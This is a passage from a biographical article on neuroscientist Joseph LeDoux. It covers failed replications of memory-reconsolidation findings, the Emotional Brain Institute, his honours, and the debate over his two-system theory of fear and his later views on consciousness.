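Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020) also reanalysed the original data. They found a difference between the groups only when they used the original team's case-by-case exclusions. It disappeared under every consistent rule they tried and when they kept everybody. They could not reproduce the key result of the second experiment even with the original participants. McIntosh and Chambers concluded that the 2010 study should no longer count as evidence for the effect in humans, but they credited the original team with acknowledging the problems and sharing their data.

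LeDoux and the other authors had by then published a correction, Schiller, Monfils and colleagues' *Addendum* (2018), which set out the exclusions. But its criteria described the team's choices after the fact and did not fit all of them. Nine excluded people met the criteria and three included people did not. According to the original paper, LeDoux had helped design the experiments and interpret the results, while others collected and analysed the data.

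I think the editors' verdict is hard to reject, because nobody else can test a result that depends on judgments no one can write down.

Luyten, Schnell and colleagues, also from Leuven, knew of no published failure to produce the effect with drugs in rodents trained with a tone. In *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats* (2021), they reported seven experiments in which they reminded rats of the tone and then injected one of four drugs, including anisomycin and the blood pressure medicine propranolol, which doctors can safely give to patients. One experiment exactly repeated a propranolol study by Jacek Debiec and LeDoux. None of the drugs weakened the memory. Together, the results were about ten times more likely if the drugs had no effect than if they had one.

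These failures do not overturn the 2000 experiment, because Luyten and colleagues injected the drugs into the body, whereas Nader had infused anisomycin directly into the amygdala. In one of their checks, cycloheximide, another drug that blocks protein production, should have weakened a new memory when given right after training, but the treated rats froze more than the untreated ones. The drug did interfere with the memory of extinction, as expected, so it had some effect. The failures count most against the hope that taking a pill after a reminder will reliably weaken a bad memory.

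*Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales*, published in December 2025, reports three experiments with 211 people in all, in which a reminder before extinction kept the response from returning. But part of the benefit appeared shortly after the training. Reconsolidation is an unlikely explanation for such a quick effect, because the memory in Nader's rats was still intact at four hours. The quick effect also disappeared when the researchers disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses, so it depended on that area working normally. A reminder may sometimes help for reasons that have little to do with rewriting the memory.

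Differences in method make the disagreement harder to settle. In *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 242 articles that tested whether a response returns with time, and found no common framework for the test. They also note that few non-drug methods have moved from the laboratory into clinical trials. As of 2026, there is much stronger evidence that recall can make a memory vulnerable than that a ten-minute break can rid people of their fears.

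### The Emotional Brain Institute

In 2008, before the human experiments, LeDoux was optimistic about treatment. He called anxiety "the low-hanging fruit of psychiatry" and told Flora that a focused research effort could solve the problem of fear. He already directed NYU's Center for the Neuroscience of Fear and Anxiety, which was funded by the National Institute of Mental Health and included teams from Rockefeller, Mount Sinai, Cornell and Columbia. In 2007 he had also become head of the new Emotional Brain Institute (EBI), a joint venture of NYU and New York State. The institute covered emotion in general rather than only fear and anxiety, and its aims included public education.

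The Emotional Brain Institute's *EBI Mission* describes the institute as a "virtual center", with researchers at NYU's main campus and medical school in Manhattan and at the Nathan Kline Institute, a psychiatric research institute in Orangeburg, New York. The state's Office of Mental Health supported the construction of new laboratories at Orangeburg. The institute's main scientific aim was to learn how the brain detects danger and puts together conscious feelings of fear and anxiety, and to look for new treatments along the way.

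Donald Wilson, who studies smell, directs the Orangeburg site. The Emotional Brain Institute's *Primary Researchers* also lists Regina Sullivan, who found that when its mother is present, an infant rat can learn to prefer a smell it would otherwise learn to treat as a warning. Christopher Cain studies how animals learn to cope with threats, including by avoiding them. At the Manhattan site, the institute lists Phelps, who has since moved to Harvard; Cristina Alberini, who studies the molecules behind consolidation and reconsolidation; and Catherine Hartley, who studies how learning and decision-making change as people grow up.

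LeDoux also wanted the institute to connect departments that rarely talk to each other. In 2011 it sponsored a conference on emotion in the humanities and the sciences, and in 2013 it sponsored a public conversation between a neuroscientist and the actors Philip Seymour Hoffman and Tim Blake Nelson. An early project with NYU's child psychiatrists taught kindergartners in New York City's public schools to manage stress.

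It is unclear how active the Emotional Brain Institute has been since LeDoux retired. Its website still lists him as director, but it also lists his main laboratory, which has closed, as being at the Center for Neural Science. The newest item on the home page dates from January 2023.

### Retirement and honours

LeDoux closed his laboratory in August 2023 and planned to retire officially two years later. On 6 and 7 December 2024, colleagues gathered at NYU's Clive Davis Institute of Recorded Music in Brooklyn for talks, which *Celebrating a Distinguished Scientific Career* records. Both days ended with music from The Amygdaloids, the band LeDoux formed in 2006 with Schiller and two other NYU scientists to play songs about mind and brain.

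The journal *Cerebral Cortex* devoted a special issue to his work. In one of its articles, *Fear, learning, and the amygdala* (LaBar, 2025), a former graduate student recalls the laboratory as open to exploration and to combining many methods. The Brain & Behavior Research Foundation's *Joseph LeDoux, Ph.D.* now lists him as professor emeritus.

LeDoux won the Fyssen Foundation's International Prize in 2005 for his research on the neural basis of emotion. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him in 2006, and he is also a member of the National Academy of Sciences. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Joseph E. LeDoux* lists other honours, including the American Philosophical Society's Karl Spencer Lashley Award and the American Psychological Association's award for distinguished scientific contributions.

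At the end of his career, LeDoux also won the Brain & Behavior Research Foundation's Goldman-Rakic Prize for cognitive neuroscience in 2025 and the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's George A. Miller Prize in 2026. The Miller Prize recognizes a career of sustained and innovative research. Gazzaniga had won it in 2003 and Phelps in 2021, according to the society's *George A. Miller Prize in Cognitive Neuroscience*.

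## What do his books argue, and why did he reject the amygdala "fear centre"?

When LeDoux published *The Emotional Brain* in 1996, few neuroscientists wrote for general readers. He told Huggett that colleagues thought such books "cheesy or sleazy". He has since written four more and changed what he calls "fear".

### Emotion without feeling

*The Emotional Brain* distinguishes emotions from feelings. As LeDoux then used the words, an emotion was the brain's process of detecting and responding to something important, consciously or not, and a feeling was the experience that might follow. He suggested that feelings form in working memory, the brain's temporary store for whatever a person is thinking about. The effects of an unconscious response, such as a pounding heart, combine there with what the person sees and remembers. The book also attacks the theory that emotion is produced by the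 limbic system, a set of evolutionarily old structures deep in the brain. LeDoux had campaigned against that theory since the late 1980s, but he told Scarantino in 2013 that he wasn't sure he had made much progress.

By the late 1990s LeDoux was frustrated with research on emotion and had turned to the molecular details of memory. *Synaptic Self* (2002), which came out of that work, argues that people are who they are because of how their neurons connect. Genes determine some connections and experience determines others, so he treats nature and nurture as two ways of wiring synapses. He calls both memory, one belonging to the species and the other to the individual. Many habits and traits operate unconsciously, and people discover them partly by watching their own behaviour, as the split-brain patient P.S. did when he saw his hand on the shovel.

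### How the amygdala became the "fear centre"

Many people first heard of LeDoux's research from Daniel Goleman, whose *Emotional Intelligence* (1995) turned the low road into the "amygdala hijack", in which an emotional reaction takes over before a person has time to think. Some people told LeDoux that Goleman had ripped him off. He disagrees, since the findings were already public, and he thinks neither of them would have been as successful without the other.

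The public, the press and many scientists came to think of the amygdala as the place where fear happens, including the conscious feeling of fear. LeDoux says he never meant this. He told Horgan that his 1996 book described the amygdala as controlling behaviour unconsciously and attributed conscious fear to interpretation, but that the idea "did not catch on".

His earlier writing mostly supports him on the substance, but less on the wording, which could have led even a reasonably careful reader to believe in a fear centre. *Are LeDoux's survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?*, a critical commentary by Scarantino, notes that LeDoux's early work already distinguished implicit emotions from conscious ones. According to *Understanding Emotions*, a review of research on the amygdala, LeDoux wrote in 2002 that the feeling of fear comes only after an unconscious reaction. But he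 called all of this a "fear system", which he later said was a mistake. NYU's list of his publications includes a 2009 review with "fear circuitry" in its title and a 2011 paper on "the neural circuits of fear". He also told Scarantino that he had once thought his research supported basic emotion theory, which holds that evolution wired a few emotions, such as fear and anger, into the brain.

### Survival circuits

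In *Rethinking the Emotional Brain*, published in the journal *Neuron* in 2012, LeDoux proposed that researchers start from the circuits that keep animals alive and ask which of them humans share, instead of starting, as they usually do, from human feelings and looking for them in animals. He called these survival circuits. His list includes circuits for defence, nutrition, fluid balance, body temperature and reproduction. He listed no circuit for anger, because an animal may attack to protect itself, compete for a mate or catch a meal, and he assigned each kind of attack to a different circuit.

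A defensive survival circuit responds to triggers that are either innate, such as the smell of a predator to a rat, or learned, as in threat conditioning. When it detects one, it sets off defensive responses and raises arousal throughout the brain, which makes the circuit itself more sensitive. The animal pays attention to the danger and stops eating or looking for a mate. LeDoux called this combined condition of brain and body a "global organismic state", which an animal can be in without feeling anything.

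LeDoux proposed that feeling fear requires a further step, in which a person becomes aware of the global state, makes sense of it and labels it. He thought this depended on networks in the prefrontal and parietal cortex that also support attention and working memory. These networks combine information about the threat, the body's reaction and similar past events. Language makes the feeling more specific, and English has more than thirty words for degrees of fear. LeDoux compared the process to making soup. Salt, garlic and water exist whether or not anyone makes soup, and the flavour depends on which ingredients the cook uses and how much of each.

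LeDoux thinks the feeling only appears to cause the bodily response, because the same threat sets off both at about the same time. But the two processes are not independent. In the 2012 abstract, he describes survival circuits as "not causally related to emotional feelings" but says they contribute to feelings indirectly. Taken literally, that is a contradiction, since an indirect contribution is still a cause. He probably meant that a survival circuit cannot produce a feeling by itself and did not evolve to do so.

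LeDoux (2014) applied the argument to his own method in *Coming to Terms with Fear*, where he referred to "so-called fear conditioning". His laboratory changed its vocabulary too. Linnaea Ostroff and LeDoux published a paper on "fear learning" in rats in 2012 and another on "threat conditioning" in 2014.

He expected other researchers to ignore what he said about consciousness, but not to reject the word "defensive", which they already used interchangeably with "fear". In a commentary, Scarantino recommends the opposite, keeping "fear" for the motivational state whether or not anyone feels it. Scarantino also argues that survival circuits have a good deal in common with basic emotions. The disagreement is partly about words and partly about what scientists can conclude about a frightened person from a rat's freezing behaviour, which matters a great deal to anyone developing a drug for anxiety.

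### *Anxious* and the two systems

*Anxious* (2015), which won the American Psychological Association's William James Book Award, applied the argument to clinical problems. LeDoux argued that fear and anxiety are conscious experiences put together by the cortex, and that the amygdala contributes to them only indirectly. In *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety* (2016), LeDoux and Daniel Pine, a psychiatrist at the National Institute of Mental Health, developed this into a "two-system" framework. They proposed that one set of circuits, mostly subcortical and including the amygdala, controls behaviour and bodily responses to threats, while another, mostly cortical, generates the feelings. They cited LeDoux's own *The Emotional Brain* among the works for the older idea of a fear centre or fear circuit.

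Their evidence included the studies of blindsight and of pictures shown too briefly to notice, in which people reacted to threats without feeling afraid. They also pointed out that people's reports of fear often match their behaviour and bodily responses poorly, and that some patients with amygdala damage still feel fear and panic.

If LeDoux and Pine are right, the usual way of looking for anxiety drugs has a serious flaw. Rats and mice avoid bright, open places, where predators can see them. A drug that gets them to spend more time in the open becomes a candidate for treating anxious people. On the two-system view, such a drug might make a person less avoidant without making them less afraid. Their best example is a group of drugs that block the effects of corticotropin-releasing hormone, which is involved in the stress response. Over twenty years, researchers repeatedly found that blocking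 the hormone made rodents less defensive, but the drugs did very little for patients. The two-system view predicts this result, although drugs that work in rodents fail in people for many other reasons.

LeDoux and Pine wanted doctors to keep using existing drugs, which help some patients, but suggested finding out which system is causing a patient's trouble. Someone with overactive subcortical circuits might do best with medication or with a therapy aimed at automatic reactions. One such therapy might show threats too briefly for the patient to notice, so that extinction could take place without much distress. Someone whose difficulty lies in the cortical circuits might instead learn to reinterpret frightening situations.

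### The case for one fear generator

Michael Fanselow, whose research on freezing had helped establish the amygdala's role, thought the proposal was dangerous. He and Zachary Pennington objected to it in a letter, *The Danger of LeDoux and Pine's Two-System Framework for Fear* (Fanselow and Pennington, 2017), and at greater length in *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework* (Fanselow and Pennington, 2018). They worried about policy as well as theory because the National Institute of Mental Health had publicised the framework in *Circuitry for Fearful Feelings, Behavior Untangled in Anxiety Disorders* (2016).

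They argued that a single "central fear generator", of which the amygdala is one part, produces the bodily response, the behaviour and the feeling. Each has its own pathway from the generator, so one can change without the others. They cited LeDoux's own 1988 experiment, which had separated freezing from blood pressure. Nobody concluded from it that the two responses came from separate fear systems, and a mismatch between a person's pulse and feelings doesn't show separate systems either. Perhaps a feeling needs a stronger signal from the generator than a racing heart does, which would explain the results with blindsight and very brief pictures.

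Fanselow and Pennington also relied on S.M., a patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides and little damage elsewhere. Researchers showed her live snakes and spiders, took her through a haunted house and played her frightening films. She never reported more than minimal fear, although she felt other emotions. LeDoux and Pine had cited research in which people with similar damage panicked after inhaling carbon dioxide. Fanselow and Pennington replied that the response to extreme, immediate danger depends more on the central grey in the midbrain than on the amygdala. They also noted that the patients who panicked had both the bodily response and the feeling of panic. If the amygdala controlled the bodily response and the cortex controlled the feeling, amygdala damage should have removed the bodily response and spared the feeling.

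Fanselow and Pennington's most awkward question for LeDoux was about his own diagrams. If felt fear comes from the same cortical circuits as any other conscious experience, something has to make it fear rather than another experience, such as a memory. In the diagrams, the signal from the subcortical defence circuit does this. Fanselow and Pennington concluded that the two-system theory had implicitly reintroduced the single generator.

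They thought the practical consequences would be terrible. If behaviour and bodily responses reveal nothing about feelings, researchers cannot use animals to study fear or learn much about it from a person's heart rate, and must rely on what people say. A soldier may play down his fear, someone who wants a prescription may exaggerate it, and a very young child can't describe it. Exposure therapy, perhaps the greatest advance in treating anxiety, came out of experiments on dogs and rats.

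### What patients feel

In a reply published alongside the 2017 letter, LeDoux and Pine said that the two systems interact, so a treatment that changes behaviour or bodily responses can indirectly change feelings. They also said that animal research remains useful for the responses animals and people share. The interaction rules out the worst consequences, which follow only if the systems do not interact. The reply is weaker on amygdala damage, because it cites the carbon dioxide experiment again without explaining why the patients also had bodily panic responses.

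The 2016 paper gives a partial answer about the diagrams. People can fear starving or freezing to death, which involves other survival circuits, and they can fear that their lives have no meaning, which may involve none. So a signal from the defence circuit can't be what makes all of these experiences fear, though it may still be why the fear of a snake feels the way it does.

LeDoux and four colleagues returned to the subject in *Putting the "mental" back in "mental disorders"* (Taschereau-Dumouchel, Michel and colleagues, 2022), which draws on decades of research on anxious patients. Some patients report intense fear while their heart rate and sweating are normal or even low, and others show the reverse. Beta-blockers can slow a racing heart and steady trembling hands without necessarily making the person less anxious. Fanselow and Pennington had written that they knew of no evidence that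 people can feel fear without a bodily or behavioural response. The patients who report fear with a normal heart rate come close to being that evidence, though a normal heart rate does not rule out every other response.

Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues trace the neglect of feelings to behaviourism, which tried to explain behaviour without referring to the mind. Drug researchers and many therapists likewise preferred what they could measure from outside, and assumed that feelings would improve along with it. But patients seek help largely because of how they feel, and they judge a treatment by whether they feel better. LeDoux has the stronger case on this point. A bolder rat or a slower pulse is poor evidence that a patient is less afraid, so trials should ask patients how they feel. This does not show that separate circuits produce the feeling and the bodily response. Fanselow and Pennington's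 model, in which a single generator works through separate pathways, can account for most of the same mismatches.

Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals, disagreed with LeDoux for nearly the opposite reason. Panksepp thought that a subcortical system, which he called FEAR, produces both the feeling and the behaviour in rats and people. If so, experiments on rats can reveal where human fear comes from. LeDoux objected that nobody can check what a rat experiences, and that rats lack some of the cortical areas he thinks human feelings depend on. The second objection depends on his theory of those areas being right, and he admitted in 2012 that scientists still understood the brain mechanisms of human feelings poorly.

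### Bacteria, rats and apes

*The Deep History of Ourselves* (2019) traces survival behaviour back four billion years. Bacteria move away from harmful chemicals although they have no nervous system, let alone an amygdala. LeDoux concludes that responding to danger may be as old as life and did not evolve to produce feelings. Consciousness came much later. In his 2022 article on the same theme, he writes that humans inherited a defensive survival circuit from other mammals, not a fear circuit.

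LeDoux never denied that animals have feelings, though this can sound as if he did. He told Huggett, however, that he had been "a little too stuck" on language and working memory, which made it hard for him to see how other animals could be conscious. Around 2018 he began using the memory researcher Endel Tulving's scheme, which distinguishes three kinds of consciousness and links each to a kind of memory.

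Autonoetic consciousness is awareness of oneself, with a past and a future, and draws on memories of one's own life. Noetic consciousness is awareness of facts and concepts. Tulving linked anoetic consciousness to procedural memory, the kind behind skills and habits, and LeDoux thinks of it as a vague sense at the edge of awareness that things are right or wrong. A woman who comes home doesn't need to tell herself that this is her apartment. If the chairs are in the wrong places and there are books on the floor, she first senses that something is off (anoetic), then understands what has changed (noetic), and then worries about what it means for her (autonoetic). LeDoux credits Panksepp's work with helping him understand the anoetic kind.

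He uses the scheme to guess what kinds of consciousness animals have, based on their brains. All mammals have a medial prefrontal cortex, which he thinks may support anoetic consciousness, so a rat might sense that a place is unsafe. Monkeys also have the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, and might have noetic consciousness as well. He suspects that only humans, and perhaps great apes, are autonoetic. He offers all this as a "maybe", but thinks that possibility is enough to justify treating animals well.

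This view is more generous than his earlier one, but it still doesn't attribute fear to rats. *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State* summarises LeDoux's 2021 account, in which every emotion is autonoetic. On this account, recognising a snake as dangerous is noetic, and it becomes fear only when a person grasps that the snake could hurt *them*. A rat that senses danger without thinking of itself in this way has some kind of experience, which many people would call fear but LeDoux would not.

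### The four realms and after

In *The Four Realms of Existence* (2023), LeDoux abandons the concept of the self, the subject of his book two decades earlier. He now thinks that "self" and "personality" are old ideas that hide as much as they explain. He instead describes a human being as four intertwined realms. The biological realm includes everything alive, and the neurobiological realm adds a nervous system, with its reflexes and habits. The cognitive realm adds the ability to form internal models of the world and use them to make decisions, and the conscious realm adds experience.

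The book closes by proposing how the last two fit together. The brain builds at least two mental models in working memory. The first, which is pre-conscious, starts deliberate actions and speech and feeds the second, which is conscious. The conscious model feeds back into the first, and this feedback keeps experience coherent from moment to moment. Because actions and words come from one model and experience from the other, what people do, say and feel need not agree, and people tell themselves stories to reconcile them. LeDoux sees this as the explanation he had been looking for since the experiments with P.S.

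He calls the idea a work in progress, and it complicates his views on treatment. He and Pine had defended patients' reports as the best available evidence of what they feel. If speech starts in the pre-conscious model, those reports are a less direct guide to experience than he and Pine suggested.

LeDoux has also become a critic of consciousness research. In 2023 he signed an open letter that called integrated information theory, a leading theory of consciousness, pseudoscience. He objects particularly to the theory's link with panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists everywhere in the universe. In 2026 he published "The Ethical Impasse of Current Consciousness Science" in *Neuron* with colleagues including Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel and Hakwan Lau. In it, they discuss problems they believe are holding the field back, including in research on whether animals, fetuses and AI systems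 are conscious.

A retrospective article, "My Fifty Years Thinking About Emotional Consciousness in the Brain", was in press at the *Journal of Neuroscience* in June 2026. MIT Press plans to publish his memoir, *Starting Over: A Neuro-Emotional, Cajun, Rock 'n' Roll Memoir*, in April 2027. He says it will explain how his lives as a scientist and a musician became entangled.
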